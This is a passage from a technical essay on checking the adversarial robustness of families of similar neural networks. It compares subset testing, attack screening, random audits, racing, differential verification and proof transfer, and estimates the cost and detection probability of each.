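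A vulnerable network left out of the subset also matters when an attacker can choose which network to attack. Helm and colleagues point out that defenders have to block many kinds of attack, while an attacker needs only one prompt that works. A choice of networks gives the attacker a further advantage. If 199 networks have a robust accuracy of 60% and one has 5%, an attacker who finds the weak one can target it and ignore the rest.

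An attacker may find the vulnerable network with much less work than the evaluator would need. Verifying one traffic-sign network on 100 images takes about 17 hours. A 40-step attack on the same images takes about 40 seconds if each step takes a hundredth of a second per image, so an attacker with copies of all 200 networks could try every one in a little over two hours. The evaluator could run the same attack first, and such screening is one of the main ways to reduce the risk.

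Leaving out a vulnerable network does no direct harm if the company uses only the networks it has tested. The other 190 may include several critical ones, but nobody will rely on them. The company still has to choose among the ten, and Le and Cao warn against simply taking the seed with the best score, because it might not score best on new images.

If the evaluator wants only an average, missing one network is usually harmless. Researchers comparing two training recipes can tolerate an error of 0.5 points when the recipes differ by 10. The same is true of mutation testing, where nobody plans to deploy the mutants. In a set of 450 mutants like those that Lyons and Ghanbari made from the hidden layers of each plain network, a wrong result for one mutant changes the mutation score by at most 0.22 points.

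### Accepting the risk

Testing a subset can be reasonable even when any member may go into use, because the alternative is often to test one network rather than all 200. If a quarter of the family has a serious weakness, testing one random network misses it 75% of the time, while testing ten misses it about 5% of the time. Ten tests are good at finding a common weakness, such as one caused by a mistake in the shared training recipe, but will probably miss a weakness in a single network.

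Whether to test the remaining 190 depends on what the tests cost and what a miss would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the family contains one critical network, and let *L* be the loss if that network goes into use. The remaining tests are worth their cost *C* if

$$C < p\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)L$$

Verifying 190 more networks takes about 3,170 hours, which costs about $6,300 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. If the company puts *p* at 2%, the tests have a 0.02 × 0.95 = 1.9% chance of preventing a loss, so they are worthwhile only if the loss would exceed about $330,000. A car that misreads a road sign could easily cause a loss that large, but an error in sorting holiday photographs is unlikely to. The loss would also be smaller if the company could quickly withdraw a faulty version.

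The company usually has to guess *p*, which is the weak point in this calculation. Published families give little reason to assume it is small. Le and Cao found their 83-point gap among only ten networks, and Li and colleagues report that catastrophic overfitting still happens occasionally with the recommended settings. But D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points on images with changed brightness. For a family and a test like that, the risk of a very weak member seems low.

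Some apparently weak members may also be no worse than the rest on new data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* describes image classifiers that averaged 94.42% accuracy, although a lucky seed could exceed 95%. Jordan split the test images in two to test whether lucky seeds were really better. Seeds that did well on one half did no better than average on the other, and Le and Cao give the correlation as only 3.1%. Leaving out the lowest-scoring of these networks would therefore have mattered very little. Le and Cao doubt that the same is true of provable robustness, and their own MNIST networks largely kept their ranking from one half of the images to the other.

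The risk is much harder to justify when the full test is cheap. Helm and colleagues collected about 1.5 million answers from language models for their main experiments and paid around $1,000. At that average price, running all 2,622 prompts on one more model would cost less than $2, and testing all 82 models would cost about $140. Large models cost more than this average, and attacks that adapt to each model need many more answers. But for a fixed list of prompts, the money saved by leaving a model untested is tiny compared with the harm a badly vulnerable one could do.

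## Lowering the risk of missing a vulnerable network

Evaluators can look for critical networks outside the subset in several ways, which take from a couple of hours to several months of computing. This section compares them using the same 200 traffic-sign networks, with ten representatives, 100 test images and 10 minutes of verification per image. A full test of one network takes about 17 hours. As before, a network is critical if its robust accuracy is below 40%.

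### Attacking every member first

The remedy that takes the least compute is to attack all 200 networks before verifying any. A 40-step attack on the 100 images takes a little over two hours for the whole family. If the attack produces an altered image within ε that a network mislabels, the failure is certain, because running the network on that image shows the wrong label. A network may still be vulnerable if the attack produces no such image.

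The number of failures sets an upper limit on robust accuracy. If a network fails on 63 of the 100 images, including any it mislabels without a disturbance, its robust accuracy is at most 37%, and the evaluator can reject it without verifying anything. If it fails on 30 images, its robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 70%.

Screening can catch networks that look ordinary on the probes but fail under a multi-step attack, such as those that lose their resistance during fast adversarial training. It will probably miss a deliberately hidden weakness. It may also pass a network like the weakest of Le and Cao's ten, if that network's low score comes partly from proofs the verifier didn't finish in time.

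The evaluator can also use the attack results to pick the weakest-looking member of each cluster for a full test. Verifying all ten would add 7 days.

A successful attack is less conclusive for language models. If 45 of 50 randomly chosen jailbreak prompts succeed, the model's attack success rate on the full list is probably between 79% and 96%, but it could fall outside that range. One harmful answer is decisive only if the company's rule forbids any such answer.

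### Testing the members farthest from their representatives

The distances between networks already show which members are unusual. A network that is alone in its cluster is tested automatically, unless the evaluator skips small clusters to save money or ignores the networks that DBSCAN leaves unassigned. Neither shortcut makes sense when the aim is to find the worst member.

In each of the other clusters, the evaluator can test the member farthest from the representative. In the family of eight, where the representatives were N1 and N12, the member farthest from N12 is N18. Testing N18 shows that its robust accuracy is 20%, which the evaluator would otherwise have recorded as 63%. For the 200 traffic-sign networks, this means up to ten more tests, or another 7 days.

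One extra test per cluster may not be enough. In the earlier example of one large group and 12 networks that resembled no others, ten representatives left at least three of the 12 untested. If two of those three share a representative, testing only the farthest member of their cluster leaves at least one of them untested. The evaluator can continue farthest-first selection until every untested network is close to a tested one.

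If the farthest member scores badly, the evaluator should move it to its own cluster rather than copy its score to the others. A good score is only weak evidence that the members in between are robust, since networks as close together as Le and Cao's can still differ greatly in robustness.

### Auditing untested members at random

A random audit can find any kind of critical network, including one that looks ordinary and resists the attack, because it doesn't depend on distances or attack results. But it needs many tests if critical networks are rare. Suppose 200 networks remain untested and ten of them are critical. The chance that 51 random tests miss all ten is

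$$\frac{149}{200}\times\frac{148}{199}\times\cdots\times\frac{140}{191}\approx 4.9\%$$

so 51 tests find at least one with a probability of 95%. Fifty tests would fall just short. If only one of the 200 is critical, the evaluator needs 190 tests for the same probability, which is almost the whole family:

| Critical networks among 200 untested | Random tests needed to find at least one with 95% probability | Verification time (days) |
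|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27 | 19 |
| 10 | 51 | 35 |
| 5 | 90 | 63 |
| 2 | 155 | 108 |
| 1 | 190 | 132 |

Screening the networks with the attack first makes the family safer, but it leaves fewer critical networks, which makes them harder to find in the audit. If the attack has already exposed nine of the ten critical networks, finding the last one with 95% probability would take 182 tests among the remaining 191 networks.

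An audit measures the copying error even when it finds nothing critical. The evaluator compares each audited network's true score with the score copied from its representative. If the two differ by about 3 points on average across 20 audited networks, the evaluator can report that as the typical error for the rest. If they differ by 25 points, the clusters are of little use for predicting robustness, and the evaluator should stop copying scores. This estimate is reliable only if every untested network is equally likely to be audited. An evaluator who audits the most suspicious networks will find more failures but will probably overestimate the typical error.

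### Racing all the networks

An audit concentrates the work on a few networks. The 51 tests above involve verifying 5,100 images, enough to test all 200 networks on 25 images each. In a race, the evaluator instead tests every network on a few images, drops those clearly out of contention, and spends the remaining time on the others.

König, Hoos and van Rijn (2024), in *Accelerating Adversarially Robust Model Selection for Deep Neural Networks via Racing*, use a race to find the most robust network in a family. It has four steps:

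1. All the networks start as candidates.
2. The verifier checks every candidate on one image, and each candidate that it proves robust gets a point.
3. Only the candidates with the most points stay in the race, including any that tie.
4. The race moves on to the next image and continues until there are no images left. If several candidates remain, the method picks one at random.

This rule can eliminate the best network because of a single image. Suppose network A is robust on 90% of images and network B on 60%. If their failures are independent, there is a 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% chance that A fails on the first image and B passes, which permanently eliminates A.

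König's 2025 thesis compares two ways to reduce this risk. One is F-Race, an existing method that drops a network only after a statistical test finds it significantly worse than the best. This is safer but slower, because the test needs results from many images to distinguish the networks.

The other way, which König and his co-authors introduced, is to change the order of the images. For each network, they compute Δ, the gap between its highest and second-highest output on an undisturbed image. If the top two outputs are 4.1 and 3.9, Δ is 0.2, so a small disturbance may be enough to change the label. They test each network first on the image with the smallest Δ, then on the others in increasing order of Δ. A network that passes the test on the images with the smallest Δ will probably pass it on the rest.

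The experiments used König's 31 MNIST networks, with ε = 0.04, and his 27 CIFAR-10 networks, with ε = 0.008. Racing with sorted images cut the verification time from 1,381 hours to 12.8 for MNIST, a factor of 108, and from 558 hours to 13.2 for CIFAR-10, a factor of 42. It selected the most robust network in both families. Without sorting, the harsh rule always selected a less robust network on CIFAR-10.

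These families were easier to race than many others would be. The verifier found no robust image at all for 12 of the MNIST networks and 15 of the CIFAR-10 networks, so they were easy to eliminate. Some of the MNIST networks were robust on every image and could never lose. The networks also differed widely in design and training. In a family of 200 similar versions, many scores would be close together, and a few images would often favour the wrong network. The evidence that the sorted race works also comes from just two selections, one per family, whereas König repeated the unsorted races with 200 random image orders.

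### Racing to find the weakest network

An evaluator worried about missing a vulnerable network needs to find the least robust networks, but König's race selects robust ones and drops weak ones too early to measure how weak they are. A network that fails on its first and most fragile image may be robust on all of the other 99 images or on none of them.

A race reversed to find the weakest network should keep the networks with the fewest points and start with the images on which each network's Δ is largest, because a network that fails even there is probably weak. If each network started with its most fragile image, many ordinary networks would fail immediately and tie with the critical one. König's results give this order some support, because the networks with no robust images failed even on images with a large Δ. But his experiments don't include a race for the weakest network, so they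 don't show how well this order would work.

The rule for dropping networks also has to be more lenient, because an evaluator who drops a critical network too early misses what the tests are meant to find, while keeping an ordinary one too long only wastes some computing. Suppose the evaluator verifies all 200 networks on ten random images and keeps any network proved robust on at most four of them. If one network has a robust accuracy of 20% and the other 199 have 60%, the weak network is kept with a probability of 97%. Each ordinary network is kept with a probability of 17%, so about 33 of them remain.

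The opening round takes 2,000 verifications, or 14 days. Verifying the remaining 34 networks on the other 90 images takes another 3,060, or 21 days. In the same 35 days, one could run 51 audits, but these would include the single weak network only about a quarter of the time. The race is much worse at finding a network just below the limit. A critical network with a robust accuracy of 35% would have a 25% chance of getting five or more proofs on the first ten images and dropping out unnoticed.

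The race does not use clusters, so it works even if networks that behave alike on the probes differ greatly in robustness. Its weak point is the choice of images. If the ten images are unusually hard for the whole family, most of the networks will stay in and the race will save little. If they are unusually easy, a weak network is more likely to be missed.

If the evaluator only needs to know whether each network meets the 40% limit, they can avoid these errors by testing every network and stopping each test as soon as its outcome is certain. A network passes once it has 40 proofs and fails once it has 61 failures. A network that is robust on 60 of the 100 images reaches 40 proofs after about 66 images on average. At that rate, checking all 200 networks takes 92 days instead of 139 and misses no critical network. The evaluator can save more time by skipping images on which the attack has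 already succeeded and starting with the images that have the largest Δ.

Unfinished proofs complicate any search for weak networks. In König's race, a network gets no point for an image that the verifier can't settle in time, so a network that is merely hard to verify looks the same as a weak one. This mistake is safe for an evaluator looking for weak networks, but it slows the race, because much of the time will go to networks whose proofs never finish.

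### Proving that two networks stay close

Unlike these remedies, differential verification can prove, for some pairs of networks, that a copied result is correct. It shows that their outputs differ by at most τ for every input in a given region, such as all images within ε of a photograph.

Suppose a verifier has shown that, throughout this region, representative *r* scores the correct label *y* at least *m* points higher than any other label *j*. If each output of another network *g* is always within τ of the corresponding output of *r*, then

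$$g_y-g_j\;\ge\;(r_y-\tau)-(r_j+\tau)\;\ge\;m-2\tau$$

Network *g* therefore gives the correct label throughout the region whenever *m* is greater than 2τ. With a margin of 3 and a τ of 1, the representative's robust result for this image is certain to hold for *g* too. With a margin of 1.5 and the same τ, *g* may still be robust, but this calculation can't prove it. The representative's verifier has to report the margin, not just that the network is robust.

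Finding a useful τ is the difficult part. For example, the outputs of two networks that compute 2.1*x* and 2*x* for inputs between −1 and 1 never differ by more than 0.1. But an ordinary verifier handles one network at a time and finds that the first output ranges from −2.1 to 2.1 and the second from −2 to 2. These ranges allow a difference as large as 4.1 because they don't account for both networks receiving the same *x*.

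Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, avoid much of this loss by analysing both networks together. Their tool, also called ReluDiff, pairs each unit in one network with the unit in the same position in the other, and tracks the difference between their activations from layer to layer. If a connection has weight *w* in one network and *w′* in the other, and carries activations *a* and *a′*, then

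$$wa-w'a'=w(a-a')+(w-w')a'$$

The first term is the difference from earlier layers, and the second is the difference that this connection adds. Both are small if the networks are nearly the same. When the resulting limit is too loose, ReluDiff divides the input region into smaller parts and analyses each separately.

Paulsen and colleagues first tested whether several tools could prove that a network gives the same outputs as an identical copy of itself. ReluDiff did so in less than a second. Another tool timed out after several hours, and a third could never have succeeded because its approximation was too coarse. *NeuroDiff* (2020) gives an example with two slightly different networks. Subtracting one network's output range from the other's puts the difference between their outputs somewhere from −21.83 to 21.12, while ReluDiff's method narrows it to between −3.11 and 2.56.

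The main ReluDiff experiments compared 49 networks with copies whose weights had been cut from 32 to 16 bits, a common way to save memory. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 limits on the output difference, and no other tool proved more than 413. The MNIST networks usually gave scores between −10 and 10, and the limit on the difference was 1, so a representative would need a margin of more than 2 for its result to apply to the other network.

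Large networks were a serious obstacle for ReluDiff. When every pixel could change by 3 of its 255 brightness levels, it took about 0.3 seconds per image for the smallest MNIST network. For the largest, with 4,096 units, it averaged 24 minutes per image and proved the limit for only 22 of 100 images. An evaluator would then do better to verify the second network directly, which is assumed here to take 10 minutes.

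Later tools are faster, but they have revealed a limitation of the approach. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) compared MNIST networks with pruned copies, which lack some of the original weights. Its tool proved limits on the output difference for 352 problems, compared with 175 for the best competing tool. But tracking differences slowed the tool down when the task was to prove that two classifiers always choose the same label. Where a network's top two labels are almost tied, a tiny difference between the networks can change which label is chosen, so a limit on that difference doesn't help.

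Teuber and colleagues therefore require the same label only where the original network is confident. If it gives a label a probability of at least δ, its score for that label exceeds every other score by at least

$$\ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

For δ = 0.9 this is about 2.2, so a difference of less than 1.1 in each output can't change the label. On networks that classify particle jets at CERN, the tool proved this agreement in 77 cases, while a leading general verifier proved it in 18. On the problems both solved, the tool was typically more than 300 times faster. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs on which the original network is unsure, and it preserves the original's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

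Like weight distance, differential verification suits compressed or lightly fine-tuned copies, whose units still correspond to those of the original. It is unlikely to help with networks trained from different seeds, such as Le and Cao's. Teuber and colleagues warn that larger weight differences may reduce the speedup.

Some recent work applies the same idea to two runs of a single network on slightly different inputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tightens the limits by treating positive and negative differences as separate cases. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) also adapts a two-network comparison method for this purpose. These tools can show that one network's output changes slowly, but an evaluator who wants to copy a result from one network to another still needs to compare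 the two networks.

### Reusing one network's proof

Proof transfer still verifies every network, but it reuses part of the representative's proof to save time. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) introduces a tool for this called FANC. It relies on a type of verifier that tracks a whole region of inputs through the network, computing at each layer a range guaranteed to contain every activation those inputs can produce.

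In one of FANC's small examples, the inputs *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> range from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.3 to 0.4. A unit in the next layer computes 5*x*<sub>1</sub> + 5*x*<sub>2</sub>, so its value lies between 1.5 and 2.5. FANC widens such ranges as long as the verifier can still prove that the remaining layers give the correct label, and the widened ranges form a template. If another version of the network computes 6*x*<sub>1</sub> + 5*x*<sub>2</sub> instead, the value lies between 1.5 and 2.6, which may still fit inside the template.

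The later layers may differ too, so FANC adjusts each template to the new version and checks that it still guarantees the correct label. It then runs the verifier on the new version only as far as the template's layer. If the ranges there fit inside a valid template, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the verifier continues to the end as usual. A poor template therefore slows verification but can't cause a false proof, so a vulnerable network won't be wrongly certified even if it looks ordinary.

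On small networks with weights stored at lower precision, FANC was up to 4.1 times as fast as the ordinary verifier, with a median of 1.55. On pruned networks, the maximum was 2.8 and the median 1.48. These figures exclude the time to create the templates. With that time included, FANC verified a series of ten networks with up to 90% of their weights pruned 1.36 to 1.73 times as fast as the ordinary verifier. At those rates, the 139 days for the traffic-sign networks would fall to between 80 and 102.

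The gain depends on how close the versions are. For a network *N* and another version *N′*, Ugare and colleagues measure

$$c=\max_{x,\,k}\frac{\|N_k(x)-N'_k(x)\|}{\|N_k(x)\|}$$

where *N<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) is the list of activations at layer *k* for input *x*. This takes very little time, since it only requires running both networks on a sample of inputs. In one MNIST network, removing 60% of the weights gave a *c* of 0.1, and FANC was 2.78 times as fast as the ordinary verifier. Removing 70% raised *c* to 0.16, and the advantage almost disappeared, at 1.09 times. An evaluator could compute *c* for every member and use proof transfer only where it is small.

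FANC's time savings also depended on the type of disturbance. It saved time when the attacker could change a few pixels, rotate the image or brighten it, but gave no overall gain when every pixel could change by up to ε, the disturbance in most of the tests described so far. All the networks had the same architecture as the original and fewer than 9,000 units, and were trained in a way that made proofs easier.

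Work since 2025 has brought modest improvements. *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses parts of the original network's proof to verify compressed versions, and reports that these parts carry over better to networks with lower-precision weights than to pruned ones. The paper acknowledges that overall performance may not be satisfactory, largely because running time depends heavily on the underlying solver.

*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that decides where to place templates and omits them when they are unlikely to help. On average, it was 1.3 times as fast as an earlier way of using templates. Reusing templates carelessly can be slower than starting again, because checking a template takes time even when it doesn't fit.

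*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses work when answering related questions about one network. The verifier records combinations of on and off units that it has ruled out, and a combination ruled out for a large ε stays ruled out for a smaller one. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. The method can't apply one network's results to another, but it would make testing a representative at several values of ε faster.

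Current verification methods don't scale to large language models, as König acknowledges, so the remedies available for those are attacks, audits and races.

### A combined budget

Suppose the company wants a score for each of the 200 traffic-sign networks and also wants to find any network below 40%. The networks form ten clusters, two of which have a single member. Ordinary members have a robust accuracy of about 60%. The evaluator could combine the remedies as follows:

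| Step | Images to verify | Days | Critical networks it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare all 200 networks on the probes and attack them | 0 | 0.1 | Those that fail under attack on more than 60 images |
| Verify the ten representatives in full | 1,000 | 6.9 | Representatives, including the two single members |
| Verify the farthest member of each of the other eight clusters | 800 | 5.6 | Members that look unusual on the probes |
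| Verify the other 182 networks on ten images each | 1,820 | 12.6 | Very weak members, however ordinary they look |
| Continue with those that have four proofs or fewer until they pass or fail | About 1,900 | 13.2 | Confirms which of those networks are below the limit |
| Finish verifying ten random networks from those that dropped out | 900 | 6.3 | Any kind, but only by luck |
| Total | About 6,420 | About 45 | |

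The total is about a third of the 139 days needed to verify everything. The last step is mainly for measuring the copying error, because ten tests among about 150 networks have only a 7% chance of including a given critical network.

The plan works better the weaker the critical network is. If the attack fails to expose a network with a robust accuracy of 20%, the ten-image check still has a 97% chance of keeping it among the candidates. For a network at 35%, that chance is 75%, and the random audit hardly improves it. The company could instead pay for 92 days and check every network against the limit, stopping each test once the outcome is certain. That would be worth the extra 47 days if a network at 35% were nearly as dangerous as one at 5%.

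A company with only two weeks could stop on day 13, after testing the farthest members. It would have tested 18 networks in full and attacked all 200, but it would rely on the attack alone to keep an ordinary-looking weak network out of the cars.
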